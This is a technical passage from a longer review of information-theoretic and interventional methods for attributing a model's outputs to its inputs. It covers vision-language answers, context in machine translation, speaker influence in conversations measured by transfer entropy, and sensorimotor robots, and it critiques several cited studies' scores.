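All three find a larger unique part for language than for the image, but their results for synergy differ. The choice of sources could explain much of the difference between Wu and colleagues and Xiu and colleagues. In the exclusive-or example, the same bit counts as synergy when the sources are the inputs and as unique to language when the sources are late positions, so both results could be correct.

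The redundancy rules cannot explain why Wu and colleagues found less synergy. For given values of I_V, I_L and I_VL, more redundancy means more synergy, and Wu and colleagues set redundancy as high as possible without making a unique part negative. The definition the other two groups use therefore gives the same amount of synergy or less.

Different definitions also don't explain the gap between Wu and colleagues' results and Amit and colleagues' results. Applying Amit and colleagues' contribution score to the averages from the first table gives language 93%, compared with 57.9% for the same model on GQA. The cause is unclear because the two groups used different questions, targets and estimators.

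Xiu and colleagues compared their scores with the effect of an intervention, removing the image. Models with more synergy lost more accuracy, with rank correlations of 0.81 and 0.74 on two benchmarks and 0.46 and 0.40 on two others. This supports the link between synergy and use of the image, but accurate models also have more accuracy to lose, and on the first two benchmarks synergy correlated almost as strongly with accuracy as with the loss of accuracy. Xiu and colleagues describe their decomposition as correlational.

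Their use of noise also mixes intervention with observation. The decomposition requires the model's average prediction over the real questions that accompany a photograph, which may differ from its prediction when the photograph is paired with a noisy question. In one example with four options, the parts add up to 2.44 bits for one model and 2.23 for another, although four options can carry at most 2 bits.

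Amit and colleagues' score leaves out synergy, so it is undefined for an exclusive-or, where the unique contributions of image and text are both zero. Oddly, when they added noise to the images, the image's share rose from 42.6% to 44.9%, and when they replaced the text with meaningless filler, the text's share fell only from 57.4% to 52.3%. An auditor could not use such a score to tell whether the model had received a real question.

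## Context and speakers in the probabilities of a language model

When the output is text, the auditor can use a language model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of training an estimator. The auditor can run the model twice on the same message, with and without a source, and compare the probabilities of the tokens that follow. This is the comparison of two forecasters described earlier.

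Suppose one person asks "Is it your dog or your cat that's ill?" and the other replies "My dog is fine". A model might give these probabilities to the words of the reply, counting each word as one token:

| Token | With the question | Without the question | log₂ of the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| My | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 |
| dog | 0.40 | 0.05 | 3 |
| is | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 |
| fine | 0.10 | 0.20 | −1 |

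The question adds 3 bits over four tokens, or 0.75 bits per token. The last token lowers the total, because a question about an ill pet makes "fine" less likely. The auditor then averages over many messages.

This average doesn't have the upward bias of estimates from counts, because the auditor does not fit the model to the log. But it equals the true conditional mutual information only if the model's probabilities are correct in both runs. Otherwise,

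average score = true information + excess loss without the source − excess loss with it

The excess loss is how much worse the model predicts than the best possible forecaster with the same information.

### Earlier sentences in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation used this comparison to find out whether their models made use of earlier sentences. A German translator has to know what "it" refers to before choosing among *er*, *sie* and *es*, and the answer is often in the sentence before. Fernandes, Yin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Increasing Context Usage in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, introduced conditional cross-mutual information for this purpose:

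CXMI(C→Y | X) = H_q(Y | X) − H_q(Y | X, C)

Here X is the sentence to translate, Y is its reference translation, C is the context, and H_q is the model's average log loss. This measure adds a condition to one that Bugliarello and colleagues proposed in 2020 to compare how hard different languages are to translate.

Two separately trained models could differ for reasons unrelated to context, so Fernandes and colleagues used one model for both terms. They trained it to translate with varying amounts of context, up to four sentences, which keeps the excess loss without context small.

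The experiments covered translation from English into German and French. The first context sentence helped most, and further sentences added little. Extra sentences in the original language sometimes reduced the score. Earlier sentences in the target language helped slightly more than those in the original. A larger model, pretrained on about 82 million English–German sentence pairs, made better use of the target-language context but almost no use of the original-language context.

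To check the measure, Fernandes and colleagues used test sets in which the model must prefer a correct translation to a wrong one. They correlated each example's score with whether context turned a wrong choice into a right one. The correlations were about 0.37 for German pronouns, 0.32 for French pronouns and 0.21 for consistent word choice in French. These results give the measure modest support, especially since the score and the model's choice both depend on the same model's probabilities for the correct translation.

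Fernandes and colleagues got better evidence by changing the training. They hid random words of the current sentence, which made context more useful to the model, and its scores rose. When they hid 10% of the words, accuracy on German pronouns rose from 61% to 66% in a model without pretraining that received one earlier sentence in each language. With pretraining, accuracy stayed at about 80%.

*When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) extended the measure to single sentences and words, to find where a translation depends on context. *Context-aware Neural Machine Translation for English-Japanese Business Scene Dialogues* (2023) used it to score preceding sentences, speaker information and scene information separately.

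### Who wrote the text

Fernandes and colleagues call their score "context usage", but they calculated it on reference translations rather than the model's own. A model could therefore rely heavily on context and still score zero or below, as with CXPlain's error-based scores.

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 when it sees a source and 0.5 when it does not. If the model writes the answers itself, the average score is

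0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits

If people write the answers and say "yes" only 20% of the time, the same two runs give −1.69 bits. The source changes the model's probabilities by the same amount in both cases, so the results differ only because the text does.

When the model wrote the text, the average score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its output distributions with and without the source. It can't be negative, and it measures an interventional effect, which is how removing the source in that particular way changes the model's output. The auditor must score the text with the same model, inputs and sampling settings that produced it. When people wrote the text, the score describes how the model predicts their words, but it doesn't show what they would have written if the source had been different.

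In *Forget BIT, It is All about TOKEN*, Bai (2025) equates next-token prediction with Granger's kind of inference and contrasts it with reasoning about interventions.

Scores from removal can point to the wrong source even for text the model wrote. In *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models*, Sun, Atanasova and colleagues (2025) gave models passages that contradicted what the models had learned in training. One passage placed the headquarters of Newport County, a Welsh football club, in Ankara. A model that answers "Ankara" must have used the passage, so the right attribution is known. They tested four attribution methods, including feature ablation, which masks each token and measures the change in the answer's probability. All four became less accurate as the context grew longer. When there were two passages, feature ablation tended to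 favour the later one, which was nearer the question.

### Blocking one speaker

Goodall, Luppi and Mediano (2026), in *Information Dynamics of Language Communication*, extended the comparison to conversations. Their semantic transfer entropy measures how much one speaker's earlier messages help to predict another's next message:

T(A→Y) = E[log p(Y | Y⁻, A⁻, Z⁻) − log p(Y | Y⁻, Z⁻)]

Here Y is the target's next message, Y⁻ the target's earlier messages, A⁻ the source's, and Z⁻ everyone else's. The calculation has four steps:

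1. Join the conversation into one sequence of tokens.
2. Run a language model on it and add up the log probabilities of the tokens in the target's next message.
3. Run it again on the same sequence, but block attention from that message to the source's messages within a window of recent turns.
4. Subtract the second total from the first, divide by the number of tokens, and average over messages.

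Blocking attention leaves every token in its place, whereas deleting the source's messages would shift the positions of later tokens and change how the model processes them. But the formula as written misses the first token of each message, because the model calculates that token's probability at the position before it, where attention is not blocked. The first token therefore always contributes zero, and a one-token reply such as "Yes" would score zero however much it depended on the question.

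### Four experiments

In the first experiment, GPT-5-nano wrote 3,000 conversations of 20 turns each, between speakers whom the prompt described as cognitively flexible or rigid. Goodall and colleagues scored the conversations with Llama 3.2-3B, a small open model. Flexible sources averaged 0.52 bits per token and rigid ones 0.46. The difference is statistically clear but small next to the standard deviations of about 0.37. The target's flexibility made no significant difference.

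The scores don't show what GPT-5-nano relied on when it wrote these conversations, because the probabilities came from Llama. GPT-5-nano also wrote both sides of each conversation from a single prompt. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge that the instruction to be flexible may merely have changed surface features of the text, such as vocabulary, and they present the experiment only as a test of sensitivity.

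The second experiment used 300 conversations from the corpus described in *Persuasion for Good* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019). In each, one participant tried to persuade another to donate part of their earnings to Save the Children. The score from persuader to persuadee was 1.70 bits per token, compared with 0.05 in the other direction, and 98% of conversations showed the same asymmetry.

Scores had no significant relationship with whether the persuadee donated. They were lower in conversations where persuaders told personal stories or cited the charity's credentials. Goodall and colleagues suggest that such messages are self-contained and give few clues about the reply.

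The third experiment compared 110 high-quality and 23 low-quality sessions of motivational interviewing, a style of therapy in which the therapist draws out the client's own reasons to change. The score from therapist to client averaged 0.76 bits per token in the high-quality sessions and 1.62 in the low-quality ones (p = 0.024). Goodall and colleagues conclude that the client drives better therapy. But their figures imply that the score from client to therapist was 0.30 in high-quality sessions and 0.19 in low-quality ones, so the therapist's words were the better predictor in both groups.

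In the fourth experiment, Goodall and colleagues applied partial information decomposition to 325 claims from student essays, each claim supported by two premises. They deleted premises instead of blocking them, and set redundancy to the smaller of the two individual scores, as Wu and colleagues did for LLaVA. They repeated the calculation with premises from unrelated essays, and again with the real premises blocked instead of deleted. The table gives the results in bits per token.

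| Part | Real premises, deleted | Unrelated premises, deleted | Real premises, blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 0.63 | 0.12 | 6.36 |
| Unique to premise 1 | 0.20 | −0.22 | 0.32 |
| Unique to premise 2 | 0.19 | −0.23 | 0.15 |
| Synergy | 0.32 | 0.51 | −0.09 |

Redundancy was much higher for real premises, which fits their shared topic. But synergy was higher for unrelated premises, so positive synergy is weak evidence that two premises work together. Goodall and colleagues attribute the higher synergy to how the decomposition divides the total when neither premise is informative alone.

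The balance between redundancy and synergy also depended on the model. Redundancy was larger with Llama, but synergy was larger with Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B. The main results of the first three experiments went in the same direction in all three models, although the difference between therapy groups was not quite statistically significant with Phi-3-mini.

### What blocking lets through and what it breaks

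Blocking attention to a speaker's messages does not remove all of that speaker's information, because the target's own earlier messages remain visible and the model attended to the source when processing them. If a persuader asks "Do you have kids?" and the persuadee answers "Two", the activations for "Two" can carry information about the question. The model can use that information to predict a later message even when the question itself is blocked, which makes the score too low. Goodall and colleagues acknowledge this kind of indirect leakage through other speakers, but expect it to be small.

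Blocking can also make the score too high, as masking can in CXPlain. Unlike the translation model, an ordinary language model was never trained to predict messages with half of the conversation hidden, so its excess loss may rise regardless of what the source said.

The last column of the table shows how large this effect can be. With blocking, the information from the first premise rose from 0.84 to 6.68 bits per token, and that from the second rose almost as much. Goodall and colleagues attribute the inflation to the hidden premises, which keep the sequence long and shift the claim's position. They argue that this cannot affect semantic transfer entropy, because its two runs use sequences of the same length.

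This explanation is unconvincing. Every score in the blocked version, as defined, is also a difference between runs on one sequence, so a constant effect of position would cancel. The inflation is nearly the same in every score, and all the scores share the run in which both premises are blocked from the claim. The model probably gave the claim an unusually low probability in that run, and blocking a speaker could have the same effect.

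PyPI's *Python Semantic Information Dynamics*, the page for the researchers' software, recommends deletion for the decomposition but lists no such option for transfer entropy. Deleting the source's messages prevents leakage, but it leaves a one-sided conversation that may also be unlike the model's training data. Replacing them with randomly chosen messages would keep the input closer to normal.

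### Could speaking first explain the persuasion result?

Wang and colleagues assigned the roles of persuader and persuadee at random, so existing differences between people are unlikely to explain the gap between 1.70 and 0.05. But the task encourages the persuader to speak first, as happens in the example dialogue they print, so random assignment does not separate the effect of being the persuader from the effect of speaking first.

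This measure favors the first speaker. When the persuadee first replies, they have written no earlier messages, so blocking the persuader's messages removes the whole conversation. When the persuader next writes, blocking the persuadee's messages still leaves the persuader's opening message, which usually reveals the topic. The gap would then partly reflect who introduced the subject.

Goodall and colleagues controlled for this in the first experiment by alternating which speaker started in the mixed pairs, excluding the first five turns, and checking the effect of speaker position. They report none of these controls for the persuasion data. Their statistical model includes role, message length and persuasion strategies, but not speaking order. The analysis kept 10,459 of 10,785 messages, dropping only about one per conversation, so it must have included most early replies.

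Blocking the opening message may also remove tokens that the model needs regardless of their content. Many language models direct a large share of their attention to the first few tokens of a text, which researchers call attention sinks. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the requirement that attention weights add up to one. A component must therefore put its attention somewhere even when nothing is relevant, and the first tokens are visible from every later position.

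"Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks" reports a test of Llama-2-13B on a long book, with the model limited to 1,024 tokens at a time. When the model kept only the most recent tokens, its perplexity, which is 2 raised to the loss in bits per token, was 5,158. When it kept the book's first four tokens and the latest 1,020, perplexity fell to 5.40. Dropping the first four tokens therefore raised the loss by 9.9 bits per token. Replacing them with line breaks gave a perplexity of 5.60, so almost none of that increase came from losing the tokens' content.

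A much smaller penalty could produce the persuasion result. Goodall and colleagues count an average of 36 messages per conversation, and the blocking window covers 16 turns. If each message counts as a turn and the persuader wrote the first one, that first message is blocked for 16 of the 36 messages, or 44%. An extra loss of 3.7 bits per token on those 16 messages would account for the entire 1.65-bit gap.

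The first experiment is consistent with this. Its window covered only five turns and the analysis began at turn six, so the opening message was almost never blocked, and scores were about 0.5 in both directions. In the persuasion data, the persuader's score fell between the opening and the middle of the conversation, as expected once the first message leaves the window. But the score would also fall if persuaders did most of their explaining early. Goodall and colleagues describe the asymmetry as stable across stages of the conversation, which is evidence against the sink being the full explanation.

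Much depends on whether the sequence began with a special start token, which can serve as the sink, and whether the target could still see it. The supplement does not say. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, measured the share of attention heads that put more than 30% of their attention on the first position, in two of the models that Goodall and colleagues used:

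| Model | Persuader to persuadee | Reverse | Heads fixed on first position, with start token | Without start token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 1.70 | 0.05 | 96.1% | 89.8% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 2.61 | 0.12 | 87.5% | 1.9% |

The sink could explain both models' results only if there was a start token and it was blocked along with the first message. If the start token stayed visible, blocking the persuader left the main sink intact in both models. If there was no start token, the persuader's first token probably served as the sink in Llama, but Mistral had almost no sink to lose and still showed the larger asymmetry. The sink also cannot explain the low reverse score, which suggests that Llama gained little from the persuadee's messages when predicting the persuader's.

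Speaking order is therefore the more likely source of bias, though a lost sink may add to it. The size of the gap is not good evidence of how much persuaders influenced the replies. The same concern applies to the therapy sessions if therapists usually spoke first. The window there was only five turns, but early turns would count more in the average for a short session than for a long one.

The auditor can easily test these explanations by dropping the first 16 turns, so that the opening message is never blocked, or by comparing conversations that the persuadee opened. Placing a few line breaks before each conversation and keeping them visible would preserve a sink without adding content. Some newer models may not need this precaution. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a gate that lets an attention head output nothing, which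 removes the need for a sink.

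## Image, question and earlier tokens in a generated answer

When a model answers a question about an image, each new token can depend on the image, the question and the tokens already written (the prefix). In *Who Drives the Probability Game of VLMs?*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored the influence of all three on each token in the answers of two vision-language models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL2-8B. They concluded that the question and the image guide the start of an answer and that the model then relies increasingly on the prefix. Their prefix score would show such a shift even in a model that ignored its prefix, but other experiments, which avoid this problem, have found that later tokens depend less on the image.

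### How the image confounds the question

Xiao and colleagues' causal graph has arrows from the image, the question and the earlier tokens to the next token. It also has an arrow from the image to the question, because people write questions about the image. The image is therefore a common cause of the question and the answer, so a question can seem to change the answer when it only indicates which kind of image came with it.

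Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more likely one particular answer y is when the question is q:

PMI(q ; y) = log₂ [ P(y | q) / P(y) ]

Its average over all pairs of questions and answers is their mutual information.

Suppose half of all photographs show a dog. Users ask either "Is that a dog?" or "Is there a dog?", and with either wording a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 if there is a dog and 0.1 if not. Users choose the first wording for 80% of the dog photographs and 20% of the others. The probability of "yes" given the first wording is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.5, so the PMI between the first wording and "yes" is log₂(0.74/0.5) ≈ 0.57 bits, even though the wording has no effect on the answer.

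The adjustment formula given earlier, known as the backdoor adjustment, removes this error by weighting each image v by its share of all runs, P(v), instead of its share of the runs with that question. This gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both wordings, so neither makes "yes" more likely. The adjustment is named after the path it blocks, which leads from the question back to the image and then to the answer.

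If an auditor shuffles the photographs among the questions, each wording comes with a dog photograph half the time, which gives the same result without a formula. Shuffling also breaks links created by unrecorded causes, such as the user's purpose, so randomised inputs are the standard for judging other estimates of what an intervention would do.

Xiao and colleagues assume that there are no hidden common causes. Janzing and colleagues show that the adjustment is valid without this assumption for a model's own inputs, because hidden causes can affect the output only through those inputs.

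### Three causal drive scores

Xiao and colleagues compare each source with a shared reference, P₀, which is the probability of the answer so far when the model receives a null image and an empty question. If y₁…yₜ are the first t tokens of the answer, the three scores are:

question drive = log₂ [ Σ P(v) P(y₁…yₜ | v, q) / P₀(y₁…yₜ) ]

image drive = log₂ [ P(y₁…yₜ | v, empty question) / P₀(y₁…yₜ) ]

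prefix drive = log₂ [ Σ P(v, q) P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, v, q) / P₀(y₁…yₜ) ]

The question drive keeps the real question and averages over images. The image drive keeps the real image and leaves the question empty. The prefix drive keeps the earlier tokens and averages over pairs of images and questions. Xiao and colleagues usually averaged over 20 images or pairs and always scored the model's original answer.

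The study used 500 questions about images and 600 about videos. The prefix drive rose quickly and stayed high, while the question and image drives tended to fall. The question drive lasted longer for videos than for images.

The image drive misses anything the image contributes only in combination with the question. If a photograph shows a red car beside a blue house, the answer "Blue" to "What colour is the house?" depends on the photograph. But with an empty question, the model might describe the whole scene, and "Blue" could be a less likely start to its answer than with no image.

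### A prefix score that rises with length

The prefix drive divides the probability of one token by the null probability of the whole answer so far. That null probability shrinks as the answer grows, so the score tends to rise whether or not the prefix matters.

Suppose a model picks each token by flipping a fair coin between two words and ignores everything else. At step t, the numerator is 1/2 and the null probability is (1/2)ᵗ, so the prefix drive is t − 1 bits. It rises from 0 at the first token to 99 at the hundredth, even though the prefix has no influence. The question and image drives are always 0.

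Xiao and colleagues justify the ratio by noting that a fixed prefix has probability 1, so the numerator equals the probability of the whole answer so far. But they fix the prefix only in the numerator. A better score would compare the next token's probability given this prefix with its probability given a random one. For the coin-flipping model, that score would be 0.

The reported rise in the prefix drive is therefore not evidence that models come to rely on the prefix. Another analysis by Xiao and colleagues has the same problem. They divided each answer into ten equal parts, sorted the answers into three groups by their scores, and described the largest group, with 74% of answers, as driven by the prefix. Dividing the answers this way aligns the positions, but a long answer will still tend to have a higher prefix drive than a short one.

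The falling question and image drives are also hard to interpret because both are cumulative. If the image stopped mattering after the third token, its drive would level off. A fall in the image drive means later tokens were less likely with the image and an empty question than with neither source. The image's contribution to a given token is the score at that token minus the score at the previous one.

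Attention to the image can have a similar problem, because attention weights add up to one and each new token can reduce the image's share. *Persistent Visual Memory* (2026) found that this share fell roughly in proportion to 1/t in Qwen3-VL-8B. *Don't Blink* (2026) checked for the problem directly and found that attention to the image was related to length but still had predictive value of its own.

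### The test against randomised inputs

Xiao and colleagues compared the question and prefix drives with the results of randomising the other inputs. For each of 50 answers, they drew 100 contexts from examples they had not used to calculate the drives. To test the question drive, they kept the question and replaced the image. To test the prefix drive, they kept the earlier tokens and replaced the image and question together. The table shows the average distance from the randomised results, in bits.

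| Source | Error of PMI | Error of causal drive | Reduction in average error | Reported reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | 7.822 | 5.434 | 30.5% | 34.8% |
| Earlier tokens | 3.660 | 2.019 | 44.8% | 47.1% |

Xiao and colleagues do not explain why the reported reductions are larger than the average errors imply. They may have calculated the percentage reduction for each answer and then averaged the percentages. For example, if the error falls from 10 bits to 8 on one answer and from 2 to 1 on another, the average of the two reductions is 35%, but the average error falls by 25%, from 6 bits to 4.5.

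More seriously, the test is biased towards the drives. The randomised reference is essentially the same score as the drives, calculated from 100 contexts instead of 20. PMI covers only the current token, so it is on a different scale. If the question added 1 bit to every token regardless of the image, the question drive would reach 10 bits at the tenth token while PMI stayed at 1. In the coin-flipping model, the prefix's PMI is correctly 0, but the reference would be t − 1, so the test would report an average error of 4.5 bits for PMI over ten tokens.

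The test also does not show that the adjustment removed confounding by the image. The version of PMI that Xiao and colleagues used for the question is

log₂ [ P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, v, q) / P(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, v) ]

Both probabilities are conditional on the image, so the image cannot confound the comparison. In the dog example, this version correctly gives 0. To test the adjustment itself, one would calculate the question drive twice, weighting images first by their overall share and then by their share among runs with that question.

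The drives also have large errors. A gap of 5.434 bits means the probabilities calculated from 20 images and from 100 images typically differed by a factor of about 43, possibly because the 20 images sometimes included the one the answer was about. Suppose an answer has a probability of 0.5 with its own image and 0.001 with any other. Its average probability is 0.026 over 20 images that include its own and 0.001 over 100 images that don't. The gap is 4.7 bits.

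In a separate check, Xiao and colleagues found that drives calculated from 4 or 8 contexts correlated at 0.997 or higher with those calculated from 16. A constant gap would not lower the correlation, so the curves may have the right shape but the wrong height.

### Removing one source at a time

Xiao and colleagues used a simpler test that gives clearer evidence. They kept the written answer fixed, removed one source at a time, and recorded the average probability of the answer's tokens.

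| Source removed | Mean token probability | Share of answers with a lower probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.717 | |
| Question | 0.438 | 99% |
| Image | 0.654 | 73% |
| Earlier tokens | 0.032 | 100% |

These differences are interventional effects, and the length problem does not affect them. Removing the question changed the probabilities more than removing the image did. The figure for earlier tokens is not comparable with the other two, because without those tokens the model has to predict, say, the seventh word of a sentence as if it were the first. Any language model would do badly at this, even one that took all its facts from the image.

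The small effect of removing the image probably understates the image's role, because earlier tokens in the answer may already convey what the image shows. If the answer begins by mentioning an oven and a sink, for example, the model can predict the word "kitchen" without seeing the photograph. When the text is fixed, the test measures only the image's direct effect on each token. The total effect also includes the image's influence through earlier tokens, and measuring it requires changing the image and having the model generate a new answer. Xiao and colleagues avoided this because they considered it computationally demanding and unstable, but an auditor needs the total effect to know how a different photograph would have changed the answer.

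### The image's influence on later tokens

Comparing next-token probabilities with and without the image at each position avoids the length problem. *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding* (2024) did this for image captions and found that, after about 30 tokens, the two sets of predictions were on average almost the same. *CRoPS* (2026) and *Countering the Over-Reliance Trap* (2026) found similar declines in the image's effect.

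*ReMAP* (2026) tested a version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 697 questions, keeping each written answer fixed and replacing the images with copies with shuffled patches. This changed the most likely next token at 11.7% of positions in the first eighth of an answer, but only 2.3% in the last eighth. Blank images gave nearly the same pattern. The probability of the token actually written did not fall consistently, so a score that considers only that token, such as the image drive, could miss part of the image's influence.

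Removing the image partway through an answer tests whether the rest of the answer depends on it. *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (Sammani and Deligiannis, 2026) applies this test to eight models. On LogicVista, a set of visual logic problems, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy was 50.9% with the image available throughout, 34.4% when the image was removed after 50 tokens, 42.9% after 100 and 49.1% after 200. Accuracy may be higher with later removal partly because some answers had already ended by then. On HallusionBench, removing the image after 50 tokens made almost no difference. As with blocking a speaker's messages, information from the image could remain in the activations of the earlier text.

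Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested whether models follow the image or their own earlier tokens when the two conflict. They let a model reason about one image, then replaced it with a similar image that had a different correct answer and added a sentence such as "Wait, let me check the image again". Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking was 34.1% accurate on the new images, compared with 88.8% when it saw them from the start. For the 32B model, accuracy fell by 48.3 percentage points in the version trained for long reasoning and by 17.9 points in the ordinary version.

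These experiments are much better evidence than the prefix drive that the model relies on the prefix. But when the user sent a new message asking the 235B model to check the image, its accuracy recovered to 85.4%. The model could therefore still use the new image after a long prefix, although it usually failed to do so while continuing its own text.

### Familiar answers and altered images

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Dang and colleagues, 2025) introduces VLMBias, a benchmark containing altered pictures of familiar things, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Models often give the correct number for the familiar version, and their average counting accuracy was 17.05%. Xiao and colleagues used 170 answers from this benchmark, of which 112 matched the familiar version and 58 matched the altered picture.

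They subtracted the average image drive from the average prefix drive, expecting the difference to be higher for the familiar answers. The AUROC, the probability that a random familiar answer scores higher than a random answer that matches the picture, was 0.767 (95% interval 0.691 to 0.839), compared with 0.5 for chance. The image drive alone gave 0.747 (0.667 to 0.824), so the prefix drive added little. The two intervals overlap almost completely.

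The image drive therefore contains some information about which answers follow the picture. But its average was negative both for answers that matched the picture (−5.63 bits) and for familiar ones (−7.84 bits). The empty question is a more plausible cause than the literal reading, that the picture made even the matching answers less likely, because a model given a logo without a question is unlikely to reply with a number.

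Subtracting one drive from the other cancels P₀ but does not remove the length problem. The result compares the probability of one token with that of the whole answer so far, given the image and an empty question. It therefore tends to rise with length. Counts are usually short, which limits the effect, but Xiao and colleagues do not report whether the two groups' answers differed in length.

The test also classifies answers by their content, without changing the picture. An auditor could replace the altered logo with the original and see whether the answer changes. If the model answered "three" for both pictures, that would be direct evidence that the fourth stripe had not affected its answer.

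### Blank images and empty questions

A model still responds in some particular way to a blank image or an empty question, so neither is a neutral baseline. The Decoder's *AI models confidently describe images they never saw* reports on a Stanford study that gave models 200 questions about images without including any image. All the leading models tested, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, described details of the missing images in more than 60% of cases. For such a model, comparing outputs with and without the image partly compares a real image with an imagined one. If the model guesses correctly, the image's measured influence will be low even if a different image would have changed its answer.

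An empty question creates the opposite problem. In one of Xiao and colleagues' examples, the model answers "+2" when asked for the oxidation state of ruthenium in a compound. The question drive is 31.75 bits, meaning the answer is about 3.6 billion times as likely with the question as with neither source. Much of this may come from the form of the question, since "+2" is an unusual reply to an empty message but a natural one to any question about an oxidation state. Comparing the question with one about another element would show more clearly what this particular question contributed.

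When Xiao and colleagues used a black image as the reference instead of their original null image, the new scores had correlations of 0.991 to 0.998 with the old ones. Replacing the empty question with "Please provide a response" gave correlations of 0.962 to 0.977. The curves kept their shape, but both versions of the prefix drive rise with length, which by itself produces a high correlation. The correlations also do not show whether any score changed sign, which matters because Xiao and colleagues interpret a negative image drive as suppression of visual information.

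The size of a score can depend heavily on how one removes the image. *Reflection Anchors for Propagation-Aware Visual Retention in Long-Chain Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) compared four methods on 500 examples:

| How the researchers removed image information | Score for correct answers | Score for incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking attention | 0.761 | 0.633 |
| Masking the whole image | 0.100 | 0.077 |
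| Adding noise | 0.029 | 0.026 |
| Removing the region relevant to the question | 0.022 | 0.015 |

All four methods gave correct answers a higher score, but the largest score for correct answers was about 35 times the smallest. A comparison between two groups of answers may therefore hold for several references, while the size of a single score means little unless the researchers state which reference they used. Real images from other examples avoid the peculiarities of a blank image, but they may contradict the question or the text already written.

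### Why use observational scores at all?

An auditor who can query the model can measure influence more directly by randomising its inputs than by computing an observational score. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) often requires the same access, because calculating it from the model's own probabilities means running the model with and without a source, which is already an intervention.

The number of model runs required is one reason to use less than full randomisation. A model can score a written answer in a single run, so testing 50 answers with 100 contexts for each of two sources takes about 10,000 runs. Testing a log of a million answers this way would take 200 million. Removing a source once per answer takes far fewer runs, and so does randomising inputs for only a sample of the log. An auditor could also use a score that takes little compute to choose which answers to test, and include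 some randomly chosen answers to find out what the score misses.

Sometimes an auditor has only a log, perhaps because the developer has replaced the model or because the auditor received records without permission to run the model. The auditor then has to estimate probabilities from the log, with the estimation errors described earlier, and can adjust for the image only if similar images occur with different questions. Unlike randomised tests, however, logs show which combinations of inputs users send.

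Shi and colleagues left out closed models because those models did not support the procedure, which changes the image while the model continues a partly written answer. An auditor can still send a closed model shuffled images and questions and compare the complete answers. If the model does not return probabilities, the auditor has to estimate them by repeating each input. An 80% chance of detecting a rise in "yes" answers from 50% to 60% at the 5% significance level requires about 390 runs in each condition. Comparing complete answers measures the total effect of the image or question, but without control over the earlier tokens, the auditor cannot separate the direct effect from the effect through those tokens.

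## Agents whose actions change their later inputs

A robot that turns its head changes what its camera records next, whereas a model that answers a question about a photograph doesn't change the photograph. The robot's inputs then predict its actions, and its actions predict later inputs, so the two series can be closely related even if the robot barely responds to its camera.

### Splitting the dependence by direction

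Massey and Massey (2005), in *Conservation of mutual and directed information*, divided this dependence into a forward part, from inputs to outputs, and a backward part, from outputs to later inputs:

I(Aⁿ ; Yⁿ) = I(Aⁿ→Yⁿ) + I(Yⁿ⁻¹→Aⁿ)

The left side is the mutual information between the complete series. The forward part is the directed information from inputs to outputs. The backward part adds up the information that earlier outputs provide about each new input, given the earlier inputs. This part leaves out the present output because the agent receives each input before it acts. *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory* (2012) points out that the directed informations in the two directions do not add up to the mutual information. Each includes the information shared by an input and output in the same step, so their sum counts it twice.

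Suppose a robot takes two steps. Its first input, A₁, is a fair random bit, and each action copies the current input with probability 0.9. The first action, Y₁, becomes the second input, so A₂ = Y₁. The forward part is 0.531 bits, all from the first step. The second step adds nothing because A₂ is already known from Y₁. Knowing A₁ leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty about A₂, which Y₁ removes, so the backward part is 0.469 bits and the total is 1 bit.

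An auditor who attributed the whole bit to the inputs' influence on these actions would be including some of the actions' influence on the inputs. But the forward part understates how strongly the robot responds to its inputs, because it counts nothing for the second input. If someone set both inputs at random, the actions would carry 0.531 bits of information about them at each step, or 1.062 bits in total.

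Tsur and colleagues showed that the backward part is also the average difference between observing the inputs and setting them. In a log, the robot's first action can be inferred exactly from A₂, but setting A₂ by hand gives no information about that action, which has already happened. The average difference is 0.469 bits. In the extreme case, a robot ignores its inputs and chooses each action by coin flip, and each action becomes the next input. The mutual information over n steps is then n − 1 bits, all of it backward.

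### Transfer entropy in three robots

Lungarella and Sporns (2006), in *Mapping Information Flow in Sensorimotor Networks*, measured transfer entropy in both directions in three robots. Roboto, a small humanoid on a stand, held a red ball and moved its arm to random positions in front of its camera. Strider walked on four legs among red and blue blocks. Madame was a simulated wheeled robot in an arena with 20 floating red spheres. All three robots found the most prominent patch of colour and turned the camera towards it. The same rule also steered Strider's legs and Madame's wheels.

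Information transfer between the camera and motors of the robot Roboto matched how the robot works. Transfer from camera to motors appeared only when the image came before the movement, and was highest at a delay of one step. Transfer from motors to camera appeared only when the movement came first. The part of the image showing the ball predicted the head's movements, and those movements predicted changes across the whole image.

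Lungarella and Sporns also intervened by replaying motor commands from an earlier run, so that the camera no longer controlled the head. Transfer entropy shrank or disappeared, though some transfer from motors to camera remained because the replayed movements still shifted the image.

The scores also depended on how often the ball moved. Peak transfer from camera to motors was 0.29 bits when the ball jumped every 5 steps, 0.23 bits when it jumped every 20, and 0.05 bits when it jumped every 100. When the ball stayed still, there was no significant transfer. The control rule was the same throughout, so an auditor who compared 0.29 bits with 0.05 would wrongly conclude that the camera had lost five-sixths of its influence.

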